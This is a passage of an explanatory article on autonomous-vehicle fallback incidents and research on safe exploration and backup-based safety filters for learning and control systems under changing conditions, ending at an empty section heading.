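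A fallback that is harmless when one car uses it can also become harmful when many cars fall back at the same time. One car that waits at a junction for two minutes is a nuisance, but dozens can block the routes that ambulances and recovery crews need. Testing each stop on its own would miss this effect. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that involve local officials and cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and roads blocked by automated vehicles.

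California has adopted some rules of this kind. Companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the Sierra Daily News, and local officials can order robotaxis to leave an area and stay out. These powers would help with cars that can still drive, but would help less in an incident like Wuhan's, where a malfunction had stopped the cars. A mass order to leave could also create more requests for help than staff can handle.

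### Would a different fallback have been safer?

The incidents point to different answers. The last column below is an inference from the outcomes, and no investigator has tested it.

| Incident | What the cars did | What they failed to allow for | What would probably have been safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Pulled over after a collision | A person under the car | Staying still |
| Waymo, 2025 | Waited for confirmation | Many simultaneous requests | Crossing in turn, or waiting out of traffic |
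| Baidu, 2026 | Stopped in traffic | An unexplained malfunction in many cars | Leaving the traffic lanes, if the cars still could |
| Waymo, 2026 | Drove into closed lanes | Construction and temporary closures | Slowing down and staying out |

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because it followed a rule that favoured getting out of the way. A rule that always favoured stopping would have prevented the dragging, but it would have made the blackout worse. Having several backups could help, provided the system can select the one that suits the situation.

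These cases do not show that stopping is a bad default. Waymo's cars apparently made most of the 7,000 crossings in the blackout with little or no help, and the company's caution at the rest may have prevented crashes. Driving on can also be worse than stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026. The software could slow a car for a flooded lane but did not reliably stop it. A longer pause would have been the better fallback there, as it would for a car about to enter a work zone.

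No one knows how often fallbacks prevent harm. To find out, a company would have to count every fallback, record what followed and estimate what would have happened without it. Waymo's account of the blackout and its recall filings contain no such figures. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers all their driving and doesn't measure the effect of fallbacks.

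The figure of 7,000 crossings has the same limitation. Even if 99 percent of attempts had succeeded, about 70 would have ended in a long stall in the road. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week, so the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn happened over nearly 3 million trips. Dividing by all trips understates the risk to road workers, because most trips never encounter a closed freeway lane. Waymo has not published how often its cars enter a closure when they encounter one.

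### What can these cases show about learning systems?

As far as the reports show, the cars were carrying passengers or driving between trips. Nobody has suggested that they were exploring by trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them. The incidents therefore cannot show how dangerous exploration is, or whether the safety methods designed for it would work on public roads.

They do show how learned components can affect a safety margin. Cruise's software used machine learning to predict that the pedestrian would clear the car's lane before the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but the car acted on it by more than doubling its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane, which left less time to respond when the Nissan threw her back. Koopman concludes that high confidence about where a pedestrian will go is a risky reason to accelerate.

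Waymo's engineers also changed the software after freeway incidents and sent the new version to the fleet, which is a slower form of learning. The June update did not prevent all entries. It may have prevented many, but nobody knows how many would have happened without it. NHTSA is investigating a similar pattern with stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of those violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed a remedy.

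Each correction is based on conditions the fleet has already met, and the next road closure may be laid out differently. An agent that explores by itself could collect evidence faster than a company that waits for incidents, but it would have to enter unfamiliar conditions deliberately, with a backup policy untested there.

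## How can an agent explore safely when regions it has checked may stop being safe?

An agent can sometimes judge a state without entering it. If a rover measures a gentle slope under its wheels and knows that the slope changes only gradually, it can infer that the ground a metre ahead is passable too. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) write in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that almost all safe exploration methods assume some continuity of this kind. When conditions also change over time, the inference becomes less reliable as the measurement gets older, as well as with distance from where it was taken.

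### Certifying a state from a distance

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turned this inference into a test with a proven guarantee. Each state has a safety value that the agent doesn't know in advance, and it must stay in states whose value is at least a threshold h. It estimates these values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar states tend to have similar values. For each state, the model gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which is small near measured states and large far from them.

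To be cautious, the agent uses the lower confidence bound l, which is the best estimate minus a chosen number of standard deviations. It also needs a Lipschitz bound L, a limit on how much the safety value can change per unit of distance. An unvisited state s passes the test if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d(s, s′) is the distance between the two. Suppose a rover's best estimate for its present position is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it subtracts two standard deviations. The lower bound is then 0.8. If h is 0.2, the rover has a margin of 0.6, and if L is 0.1 per metre, every state within 6 metres passes.

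Before the agent may enter such a state, it also needs a safe route there and a safe route back. It then considers the permitted states where a good reading would certify more states as safe, and visits the one it is least certain about. The safe set therefore grows outwards from a few starting states. Unlike the method of Hans and colleagues, this method needs no separate backup policy, but every route back runs through states that the agent certified earlier.

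Turchetta and colleagues point out that the task is impossible without some regularity, for example if safety is discontinuous. A crevasse 3 metres from the rover would pass the test above, because the chosen value of L is valid only if there are no crevasses.

The method also assumes that safety values stay fixed. For each state, the agent keeps the highest lower bound it has ever calculated, so a state certified as safe stays certified. This makes good use of data if safety values do not change. If they do, the agent keeps relying on old favourable bounds, even for states that are no longer safe.

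### Certificates that expire

A natural repair is to subtract something for age. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, use one Lipschitz bound for distance, L_s, and another for time, L_t. The test becomes

l(s′) − L_s × d(s, s′) − L_t × (time since the estimate for s′) ≥ h

If safety can change by at most 0.02 per step, the rover's margin of 0.6 lasts 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 steps. States further from the measured spot start with a smaller margin, so theirs runs out sooner.

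| Distance from the measured spot | Margin at the start | Steps until the certificate expires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.6 | 30 |
| 2 m | 0.4 | 20 |
| 4 m | 0.2 | 10 |
| 6 m | 0 | 0 |

The certified circle shrinks by 20 centimetres per step unless the rover takes new measurements. A state whose certificate has expired may still be safe, but the rover can no longer guarantee that it is.

A single sudden drop in safety can defeat the scheme. Suppose the true safety value falls by 0.7 at step 5. The calculated margin is still 0.5, but the true margin is −0.1. Only a new measurement can correct the error, and if the rover has to enter a state to measure it, the correction may come too late. Setting L_t at 0.7 to allow for such drops would not help, because a margin of 0.6 would then run out before the end of the first step. Wachi and colleagues accept this limit and exclude hazards that emerge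 suddenly between one step and the next, along with yes-or-no hazards such as cliffs and rocks.

Past readings are also unreliable for estimating L_t. In BurnSim, for example, resting humming can stay constant while the turbine drifts to its threshold. An agent that estimated L_t from those readings would set it to zero, and its certificates would never expire.

### Running out of safe moves

In a fixed environment, an agent only needs a route back to states it has already certified as safe. If the environment changes, those states may be unsafe by the time the agent arrives, so it needs a move to a state that will be safe at the next step. This makes the definition of a safe state circular, because which states count as safe now depends on which will count as safe next. Wachi and colleagues avoid this circularity by replacing the future safe set with a cautious estimate, made up of states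 that the formula can already certify for the next step.

They warn that a shrinking safe space may still leave an agent with no viable action. Their check makes this less likely, but it looks only one move ahead. A solar-powered rover on a shrinking patch of sunlight could pass the check at every step and still end on the last lit square, surrounded by shadow. It would have left the safe region long before that, perhaps when it first drove onto the patch.

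To reduce this risk, the algorithm chooses its next state by favouring both states it is uncertain about, because it can learn more there, and states with high estimated safety, because these are likely to stay safe for longer.

Wachi and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated 20-by-20 grids and on a simulated landscape, about a kilometre across, near the Moon's south pole. In the lunar simulation, the safety value was brightness, because the rover needed sunlight for power.

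| How the agent explored | Failures in 100 grid runs | Unsafe actions on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 0 |
| Modelling distance and time separately | 25 | 14 |
| Ignoring time | 36 | 17 |
| Moving at random | 100 | 47 |
| Seeking information without regard to safety | 100 | 55 |

Ignoring time did not give the agent more freedom. On the grids, it recognised 28 percent of the safe states, compared with 43 percent for the full method, and about a fifth of the states it counted as safe were unsafe. Old readings led it to reject safe states and accept unsafe ones. The full method was cautious too, and on the Moon it recognised only 24 percent of the safe states.

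The lunar test may have been easier than real conditions. The researchers interpolated linearly between five images of the region to fill in 200 time steps of about 1.8 hours each, so brightness changed gradually from one image to the next. At a real site, the edge of a shadow could darken a 10-metre square much faster.

The perfect scores don't test the guarantee either. The proof requires a confidence interval that widens as measurements accumulate. For a 5 percent chance of failure, its formula gives hundreds of standard deviations by step 100, which would leave almost nothing certified as safe. The experiments used about 1.4 standard deviations throughout. The method evidently works well in these simulations, but with far less protection than the theorem requires.

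### Tuning a machine while its limits move

The same reasoning applies to an engineer, or an algorithm, trying out settings on a running machine. SafeOpt, a widely used method, starts from a setting known to be safe and tests others nearby. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt to changing conditions. The adapted algorithm, TVSafeOpt, subtracts an allowance for possible change at every update, so its safe set can shrink as well as grow.

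In their first example, the safe settings form a disc that moves away and back every 50 steps. By the example's equations, the starting setting is outside the disc from about step 18 to step 32 of each cycle, but SafeOpt always treats it as safe. TVSafeOpt dropped that setting when it could have become unsafe, and its safe sets stayed inside the true safe region in the three snapshots the researchers compared.

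A more realistic test used three gas compressors with changing demand and gradual wear. TVSafeOpt's safe sets still contained some unsafe settings, but 73.9 percent fewer than SafeOpt's. However, they also covered 40.0 percent less of the true safe region. TVSafeOpt's cumulative regret, the total performance it lost compared with the best choice at each step, was 74.9 percent higher than SafeOpt's.

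Sometimes the safe set becomes empty, either because no safe setting exists any more or because the allowance has excluded every safe setting. TVSafeOpt then stops, but the compressors still have to run at some setting or shut down. The operator therefore needs a backup policy from another source, and that policy has to work under the new conditions.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz bounds are hard to estimate in practice, and they offer a version that uses only the Gaussian process. This version still makes an assumption about how quickly safety changes, because the model needs a time scale over which safety values stay similar. If that time scale is too long, the algorithm relies on old data for too long.

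*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) presents ETSO, an algorithm that tunes the controller of a small drone. ETSO waits for signs of change instead of allowing for drift. If a flight goes much better or worse than predicted, ETSO discards its safe set, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again.

In simulation, the researchers cut some of the drone's control gains to 65 percent. SafeOpt kept exploring from its old safe set and crashed in all 50 runs. ETSO never crashed, and neither did a version of SafeOpt that had finished exploring before the change. The old safe set was therefore good enough for the controller already in use but not for trying new ones. On real drones, with a bigger cut in the gains, both versions of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs and ETSO in none, but ten runs are too few to show a reliable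 difference.

ETSO's guarantee holds only if the algorithm detects every important change, the backup controller works in every situation, and the drone survives the first flight after a change. That first flight is when an old certificate is most dangerous, yet the guarantee assumes the drone survives it. Detection is also hardest during exploration, because ETSO allows larger prediction errors when it tries settings whose outcomes are uncertain.

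### Doing without smoothness

Sensors offer a way to handle safety that changes steeply from place to place. In their 2021 work on driving and robots, Wachi and colleagues let the agent observe features of nearby states before it enters them, such as distances to hazards. The agent learns how features relate to safety:

safety of s = μ(φ_s · θ)

Here φ_s is the list of features for state s, θ is a list of weights that the agent learns, and μ is a known increasing function. Neighbouring squares can have very different safety values if their features differ.

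On a simulated grid of 25 by 25 squares, an agent using the new method could see the features of 49 squares at a time and made no unsafe moves. An agent that learned from the same features but ignored safety averaged 3.4 unsafe moves, and one that moved at random averaged 49. Methods based on Gaussian processes also made no unsafe moves, but the new method was faster, and a Gaussian-process method could not finish in a reasonable time on a grid of 150 by 150. In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the agent had to reach a goal without touching hazards. It took no unsafe action in 200 runs, while three established learning methods with safety constraints made mistakes as they learned. All the agents received 40 sample measurements in advance.

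These results concern abrupt differences between places, not abrupt changes over time. They hold only if the link between features and safety stays the same. If a dark patch of road used to mean water and now means ice, a sensor that records only darkness will mislead the agent. The algorithm also keeps the highest lower bound it has calculated for each state, as Turchetta and colleagues' does, so if a hazard moves onto a square the agent has already certified, a worse reading does not lower the bound. To cope with traffic, the agent would have to discard old bounds as the scene changed.

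Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues (2022) dealt with abruptly changing conditions in *SCOPE*, which aims to run programs quickly on computer servers without exceeding a power limit. Power use can change dramatically from one second to the next, so they rejected the assumption of a Lipschitz bound.

Their first experiments showed that a safe set can become unsafe when the program or its input changes. They found hardware settings that kept one program within the limit, then used them for another program, which exceeded the limit 32 times and took 190 seconds. With settings chosen for that second program, it finished in 142 seconds without exceeding the limit. Even a new input of the same size for the original program caused 20 violations, most of them within a 20-second stretch.

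The SCOPE system measures power continuously and refits its model at every adjustment. If power exceeds the limit, it reacts at once instead of finishing the planned measurements. It considers only settings close to the most recent one that proved safe, because a small change in settings usually has a small effect. SCOPE still assumes smoothness, but only as a rule of thumb, and it offers no guarantee.

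Across 12 programs and 1,920 possible hardware settings, SCOPE exceeded the limit 11.93 times less often than StageOPT, a relative of SafeOpt that stops updating its safe set after an initial phase. It exceeded the limit 54.1 times less often than RAPL, the power limiter built into Intel processors, but some of the limits were lower than RAPL could reach. Removing SCOPE's rule of staying close to the last safe setting increased violations by a factor of only 1.38, so that rule accounted for little of the improvement. Continuing to update the model probably mattered more.

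SCOPE often detects a change by exceeding the limit. Kim and colleagues consider rare, small violations tolerable in data centres, where a brief excess of power may do little damage. In a car, detecting weak brakes this way could cause a crash.

### What a limit on total violations allows

Other guarantees for changing environments concern how well a policy performs on average. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) starts from an existing policy that people consider safe, such as a doctor's initial prescription. A new policy may replace it only if, with a chosen probability, it will do at least as well in a future episode (one complete run of the task).

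The SPIN method uses records of past episodes to estimate how a new policy would have performed in each of them. It fits a trend to these estimates and extends the trend into the future, with a confidence interval around the forecast. It does the same for the existing policy. SPIN switches to the new policy only if the lower bound of that policy's forecast is above the upper bound of the existing policy's forecast.

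The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed in cycles, and aimed for a failure rate of at most 5 percent. The table shows how often each method chose a policy that did worse than the safe one.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Same kind of check, ignoring change | No safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
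| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The method that ignored change did worst when change was slow. Fast change made its data so noisy that it rarely reached the confidence level needed to replace the safe policy. Under slow change the data looked consistent, so the method replaced the safe policy more often, using data that no longer applied. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow change can be more deceptive than fast change.

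SPIN requires a policy's performance to follow a smooth trend. Limiting how fast the environment changes does not guarantee this, as the SPIN paper's bound shows. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each later reward counts 1 percent less than the one before. A policy's total reward then lies between −100 and 100. If the probabilities of what happens next can shift by a total of 0.001 between episodes, the bound lets the expected total change by 9.9 per episode. After about 20 episodes, the bound allows any total from −100 to 100.

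SPIN does not protect the agent when the trend breaks. Chandak and colleagues give physical damage to a robot, upgraded sensors and a completely new task as examples of such breaks.

Instead of limiting the speed of change, Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, limit its total amount. The agent knows this limit, called a variation budget, and periodically discards its old estimates and starts again. In each episode m, the policy's expected safety score V_m should be at least b_m. The violation over M episodes is

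max(0, (b₁ − V₁) + (b₂ − V₂) + … + (b_M − V_M))

For environments with a small number of states and a fixed variation budget, one of their results gives a bound on the total violation that grows roughly as M to the power 2/3, where M is the number of episodes. With eight times as many episodes, the bound on the total is four times as large, so the bound on the average violation is half as large. The average approaches zero as the number of episodes grows. A similar bound applies to regret.

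Such a bound does not exclude a fatal step, partly because good episodes can offset bad ones. Suppose scores range from 0 to 10 and the required minimum is 5. A policy scores 5.01 in 999 episodes and 0 in one. The shortfalls from 5 sum to 999 × (−0.01) + 5 = −4.99, so the recorded violation is zero, even if the score of 0 represents a fatal crash.

A policy's expected score can also be acceptable even when some attempts within an episode end in disaster. A policy that scores 10 on 60 percent of attempts and crashes with a score of 0 on the other 40 percent has an expected score of 6, which satisfies the constraint every time.

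The variation budget also does not prevent sudden change. Suppose the safety value can change by a total of 1 over 1,000 steps. If the change is spread evenly, the value shifts by 0.001 per step, and a margin of 0.6 lasts 600 steps. But the whole change could also come in one step and eliminate the margin. Ding and Lavaei explicitly allow for environments that stay constant between sudden switches.

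They choose this measure for supply chains and energy systems, where a surplus at one time can make up for a shortage at another. They also state that the constraint may be violated in individual episodes. A useful guarantee for a car or a turbine has to cover every step, which again requires limiting how much can change in one step.

### Testing the brakes in the rain

An agent whose certificates expire has to keep measuring, but measuring can be dangerous. In an early version of their work on safe exploration, Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a self-driving car that needs to check its brakes when it encounters rain or snow, but should do so only when the check is safe.

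The earlier bend, which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.51 at 20 m/s, shows why this is difficult. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² on the approach and doesn't skid, it learns only that friction is at least 0.31. To show that friction is at least 0.51, it has to brake at 5 m/s², which would make it skid if friction were lower. On a straight, empty road the skid may do no harm, but in the bend or just in front of another vehicle it could cause a crash.

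Testing on the straight is therefore better, but the result has to apply to the bend. Suppose the car brakes at 5.9 m/s², which shows that friction is at least 0.60, or 0.09 more than the bend requires. If friction along the route can fall by at most 0.001 per second of driving, the result remains valid for 90 seconds, or 1.8 kilometres. But if the bend is on a frozen bridge and the road before it is only wet, the test makes the bend seem safer than it is.

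Yang and colleagues analyse safe exploration in an environment that stays fixed. Their feasible zone is a safe region of state-action pairs. The agent does not know exactly what its actions will do, so its model gives a set of possible next states for each pair, all of which must lie within the zone. A less certain model therefore means a smaller zone. But the agent can collect data only inside the zone, so a smaller zone limits how much it can improve the model.

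Their method alternates between finding the largest zone that the current model allows and using data from that zone to rule out possibilities elsewhere. They prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it reduce uncertainty about what lies outside, which requires some form of continuity. The process ends at an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve. The final zone may be smaller than the true one, because the agent may have no safe way to check some safe actions.

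This process can also run in reverse in a changing environment. As data age, the model becomes less certain, the zone shrinks, and the agent can collect data in fewer places. The following calculation applies the rover's figures to a straight track that is safe along its whole length, with a true margin of 0.6 throughout. The rover moves 1 metre per step, measures wherever it goes and drives back and forth to keep its certificates valid.

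| Largest possible change per step | How long a certificate lasts | Length of track the rover can keep certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 steps | about 33 m |
| 0.02 | 30 steps | about 18 m |
| 0.04 | 15 steps | about 10 m |

In the middle row, for example, the certificate at one end of the track lasts 30 steps after the rover leaves. Before it expires, the rover must return to within 6 metres of that end, the range of a new measurement. It can therefore drive 18 metres away and 12 metres back. If it goes further, the end of the track drops out of its safe set, even though nothing there has changed.

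The rover could cover more ground with a sensor that measures from a distance or with readings from other rovers. Either would let it renew a state's certificate without entering that state, as long as the readings are reliable under the new conditions. Otherwise it has to accept a smaller region or a greater risk.

Moldovan and Abbeel recognise that exploration may be impossible within the required safety limits. In that case, their agent stops exploring and maximises safety. This is sensible in the short run, but the agent still has to work out which action is safest from the data it already has. The longer it goes without testing its brakes, for example, the less evidence it has about whether braking is still the safest action.

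## How far can changes be guarded against in advance?

Designers can allow for some changes in advance by building extra margin into a machine's safety filter. How much protection the filter gives depends on which changes they anticipated and whether the backup policy still works after those changes.

### How a filter uses a backup policy

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three filters in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. All three rely on the same kind of test, which in its simplest form has four steps:

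1. Simulate the proposed action for a short interval.
2. Simulate the backup policy from the state the action leads to.
3. Check that the whole simulated path avoids harm.
4. Check that the path ends in a set of states that the backup can hold indefinitely, such as standing still.

The machine takes the action if the path passes and switches to the backup if it fails. The simulation may cover only a few seconds, but the protection lasts longer, because every accepted action comes with a backup path that has already passed. When the next proposal fails, the machine can still follow the path that passed one step earlier.

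If the earlier car were approaching a wall at 20 m/s on a dry road, the filter would let it hold its speed for another second when it was 60 metres from the wall. At 40 metres, the filter would make the car brake, and it would stop 15 metres short of the wall.

The simple version, model predictive shielding, checks only a switch to the backup after one interval. A filter named gatekeeper searches for the longest time the main policy can run before a switch that still works. The third filter, the backup control barrier function, changes the proposed command as little as possible to keep the backup available, rather than switching to it.

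All three depend on the quality of the backup and the accuracy of the simulation's model. If the road is snowy but the simulation assumes dry asphalt, the filter still lets the car hold its speed at 60 metres, even though a crash is already unavoidable.

### Designing for a range of conditions

Robust design requires the path to pass under every condition in a chosen range. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) and *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, assume that the backup can keep the system within its set of states under every disturbance up to a stated size. Both acknowledge that the set may have to be smaller as a result.

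Guarding against slippery roads means limiting a car's speed. Suppose a car has 60 metres of visible road ahead and must always be able to stop within that distance, ignoring reaction time. Its permitted speed depends on the lowest friction its designers planned for. The last column shows how fast the car would still be going after 60 metres of full braking if the true friction coefficient were 0.15.

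| Lowest friction planned for | Permitted speed | Speed after 60 m if friction is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.7 m/s | 27.7 m/s |
| 0.50 | 24.3 m/s | 20.3 m/s |
| 0.30 | 18.8 m/s | 13.3 m/s |
| 0.15 | 13.3 m/s | 0 m/s |

A car designed for 0.15 takes 2.3 times as long to cover the same distance as one designed for 0.80, even in a dry summer. Each of the other designs is safe down to its own limit but has no safety guarantee below it.

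A small step outside the range can have a large effect. If the designers planned for friction of 0.30 and it is 0.28, only 7 percent lower, the car is still moving at 4.9 m/s at the end of the 60 metres, about a quarter of its original speed. Braking reduces the square of the speed by the same amount each metre, so the speed itself falls fastest in the last few metres.

Building margin into the backup itself can sacrifice less reward. BurnSim's backup fails once the amplification factor g passes 2.357, but a version that kept fuel one step lower, between 0.35 and 0.40, would work until g reached about 2.67. At rest, this version would earn about 22 percent less reward, but only while the backup was running, so the overall loss is small if fallbacks are rare. A long enough upward drift in g will still reach the higher threshold.

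The slipperiest road is the worst case for braking, but other tasks have no single worst condition. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. Its backup policy can recover from one set of states on a sharp left bend and from a different, overlapping set on a sharp right bend. A filter that allows for both bends can use only the overlap, which is smaller than either set.

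One remedy is to divide the range of conditions into narrow bands and compute a safe region for each in advance. While the robot drives, the filter uses the overlap of the safe regions for only those bands that could apply before a recovery would be complete. This works well for bends, because the robot has a map of its path. A car rarely has data on the friction of the road ahead, so its filter would have to include nearly every band. The method also covers only conditions within the range that the designers divided up.

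### When the probabilities are uncertain

A worst-case design guards against a rare gust as fully as a common one. Designing for a small probability of failure is less restrictive, but requires knowing how likely each disturbance is. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that falls between these approaches. Its filter, a version of gatekeeper, starts from a best guess at the probability distribution and protects against every distribution close to it. These distributions form what is called an ambiguity set.

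In this work, a distribution belongs to the set if shifting each possible disturbance by at most a distance β can turn the best guess into it. A computer cannot simulate every such distribution, so the filter simulates only the best guess. If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of disturbance, a shift of β can reduce it by at most L × β, so the filter counts a run as a failure if its margin is L × β or less. For a simulated racing car, L was 2 and β was 0.25, so a run had to clear the edge of the track by more than half a metre.

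The filter simulates hundreds of runs for each possible time of switching to the backup and uses the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the chance of harm. It then picks the latest switching time with an acceptable limit.

| Simulated machine | Compared with | Safe runs before | Safe runs with the new filter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that cannot stop, 25 runs | Ordinary gatekeeper | 16% | 96% | 7.5 s to the goal instead of 6.5 s |
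| Racing car, 50 runs | No filter | 76% | 92% | 51.6 m/s instead of 52.5 m/s |
| F-16 fighter in a canyon, 50 runs | No filter | 40% | 88% | 194 m/s instead of 200 m/s |

These are large gains for little lost speed, but the jet still failed in six of 50 flights. The researchers had allowed a 5 percent chance of failure, which would mean two or three. The theorem's guarantee covers each decision separately, so the risk can build up over a flight. It also requires a verified backup policy, but the researchers designed the backups for the jet and the racing car by hand and did not verify them.

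Cherenson and colleagues assume that one backup policy can, with high probability, keep the machine within a known set of states for every parameter value under consideration. This assumption is the main weakness when operating conditions change. The parameters describe the unsafe area, such as the location and size of obstacles. The simulations test whether the machine reaches the set safely, but the filter relies on the assumption that the backup can keep it there afterwards.

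The backup policy for the vehicle that cannot stop is to slow down and circle. At its minimum speed of 9 m/s and maximum turning rate of 45 degrees per second, its tightest circle has a radius of about 11.5 metres. If damage halved the turning rate, the radius would double to about 23 metres, and the circle might no longer fit between the obstacles. A larger β would make the filter leave more room on the way to the circle, but it would not restore the vehicle's ability to turn.

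### Training a robot to stay recoverable

A filter can also run while a policy trains, so that the policy learns to keep a way out. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this with a four-legged robot that has to cross a room full of obstacles. The robot's backup is to stop. Ten times a second, the filter predicts this stop over the next 4 seconds and checks 20 moments along it against 120 laser readings, for a total of 2,400 clearances. It combines these clearances with its other conditions into a single margin and makes the smallest correction to the internal command that satisfies the resulting constraint.

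The researchers trained the robot in simulation on five maps and tested it on three new ones. The low-shift map had more obstacles than the training maps, the medium-shift map had narrower passages, and the high-shift map had obstacles of new sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. The comparison filter below checks only the robot's current state and doesn't predict a stop.

| Map | Success with SAFTER | Success with the current-state filter | Travel time with SAFTER | Travel time with the current-state filter |
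|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shift | 98.8% | 69.0% | 30.7 s | 26.9 s |
| Medium shift | 88.6% | 48.4% | 28.1 s | 24.8 s |
| High shift | 61.4% | 33.8% | 29.4 s | 25.9 s |

Successful trips took 13 to 14 percent longer with SAFTER, a modest delay given how many more trips succeeded. On two maps, a real robot using SAFTER succeeded in 73.3 and 76.7 percent of trials, compared with 56.7 and 16.7 percent, respectively, using the current-state filter.

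On the high-shift map, however, 38.6 percent of trips failed, all through a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall, even though the filter was running. If the filter guaranteed safety by itself, bad policies would have left robots slow or stuck instead of causing crashes. Much of the success came from what the policy had learned. During training, SAFTER accounts for how a slightly different command would have changed the filter's correction. When Cinun and Hu left this out but kept the same filter, success under high shift fell to 6.2 percent.

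Penalising the policy for needing corrections also had a mixed effect. Without the penalty, success rose from 61.4 to 76.2 percent under high shift but fell from 98.8 to 95.6 percent under low shift. The penalty may have fitted the policy too closely to the training maps.

These tests changed the layout of the obstacles but kept the robot's legs, its sensors and the floor the same, so its backup worked as well as it had in training. In the filter's model, the robot stops from 2 m/s within about 25 centimetres. It might slide further on a wet floor, but none of the three maps tests that. Cinun and Hu state that their guarantee doesn't cover hidden obstacles, moving obstacles missing from the model, or errors in how the robot's body follows commands.

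### Several backups instead of one

If a change can make one backup policy fail, it makes sense to have others. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Policy Library CBF* (CBF stands for control barrier function). They simulated a delivery robot in a hospital corridor with 50 people walking about and stretchers that filled the corridor's usable width. The robot could not pass the stretchers, and stopping left it in their way. It could not outrun them indefinitely either, because they moved at 3 m/s and its top speed was 2.85 m/s.

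Their filter simulates a library of manoeuvres in parallel, including stopping, reversing, turning in 12 directions and entering a nearby room. It succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, usually by waiting in a room until the stretchers had passed. Filters whose only backup was to retrace the robot's route succeeded in at most 14 of them.

However, a bigger library was not enough. The new filter picks the manoeuvre that leaves the widest choice of commands. When the researchers changed it to pick the manoeuvre that altered the proposed command least, it succeeded in only 1 case. Small corrections may keep the robot close to its plan until it has no room left to make a large one.

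The library also has to contain a suitable escape manoeuvre. The paper proves that if some manoeuvre would avoid every obstacle with room to spare, a library that covers the possible manoeuvres finely enough will also contain a safe one. For example, if the best escape clears everything by half a metre, the library needs a path that stays within half a metre of it. Tighter spaces therefore need larger libraries. The guarantee covers only the simulated 7.2 seconds unless the manoeuvres also end in states that the robot can hold.

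Having several backups enlarges the safe region, because a state is safe if at least one of them works from it. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a simulated satellite that must keep its heat shield turned towards the Sun. The satellite could follow a path around the edge of the permitted directions when it had five backups, each steering towards a different direction, but not when it had only one.

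*SafeSpace* blends the backups' regions into one filter so that commands never jump when the system moves between backups. This requires that, wherever regions overlap, a single command satisfies the conditions of all the backups involved. If one backup swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, there may be no such command close to the obstacle, for the same reason that averaging their steering commands would cause a collision.

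Jäger and colleagues instead have the machine switch outright from one backup to another. It may switch only if its predicted state lies in the new backup's safe region under every condition that could apply during the recovery, and only if the new backup has a shorter maximum recovery time. The second requirement prevents the machine from flipping back and forth between two backups, and because there are finitely many backups, the switching has to end.

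A filter that approves only actions that are safe under every condition can reject an action that would in fact be safe. If one of the lanes beside a car is clear but the car's sensors don't show which, the filter can approve neither a left swerve nor a right one. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer had the same problem when its route home depended on which possible world it was in.

Several backups may also share a weakness. In *Policy Library CBF*, every simulated manoeuvre uses the same model of the robot and the same picture of its surroundings, so one error in either can make them all look safe. On a real machine, the backups may also depend on the same tyres, battery or valve.

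Having several backup manoeuvres gives only limited protection against changing conditions. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 30 metres ahead can avoid it by braking or swerving on a dry road, but only by swerving if the friction coefficient is 0.5. At 0.15, it can do neither in time. If the filter's model is still set for a dry road, the filter will approve both manoeuvres in all three cases and may brake when only swerving would work.

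### Matching the response to the change

Choosing the right backup therefore requires some idea of what has changed. *Defining safe system response to changes*, assurance guidance from the University of York, asks developers to define a safe response for each potentially unsafe change and link it to the safety analysis of the whole system. It says that handing control to an operator may be the safest response to some changes but unsafe for others. San Francisco's power cut was arguably a case where it was unsafe, because so many robotaxis requested help at once. The guidance doesn't yet explain how to work out the response, and its entry for practical advice reads "To be determined".

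The methods above suggest that extra margin can guard against drift and weather, which designers can often put bounds on. After a component failure, the machine needs a backup that doesn't use the broken part, and designers must build that backup in advance. Neither measure is enough when the rules change. If a lane closes, for example, the filter will keep approving paths through it until it receives the new rule.

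### What caution costs

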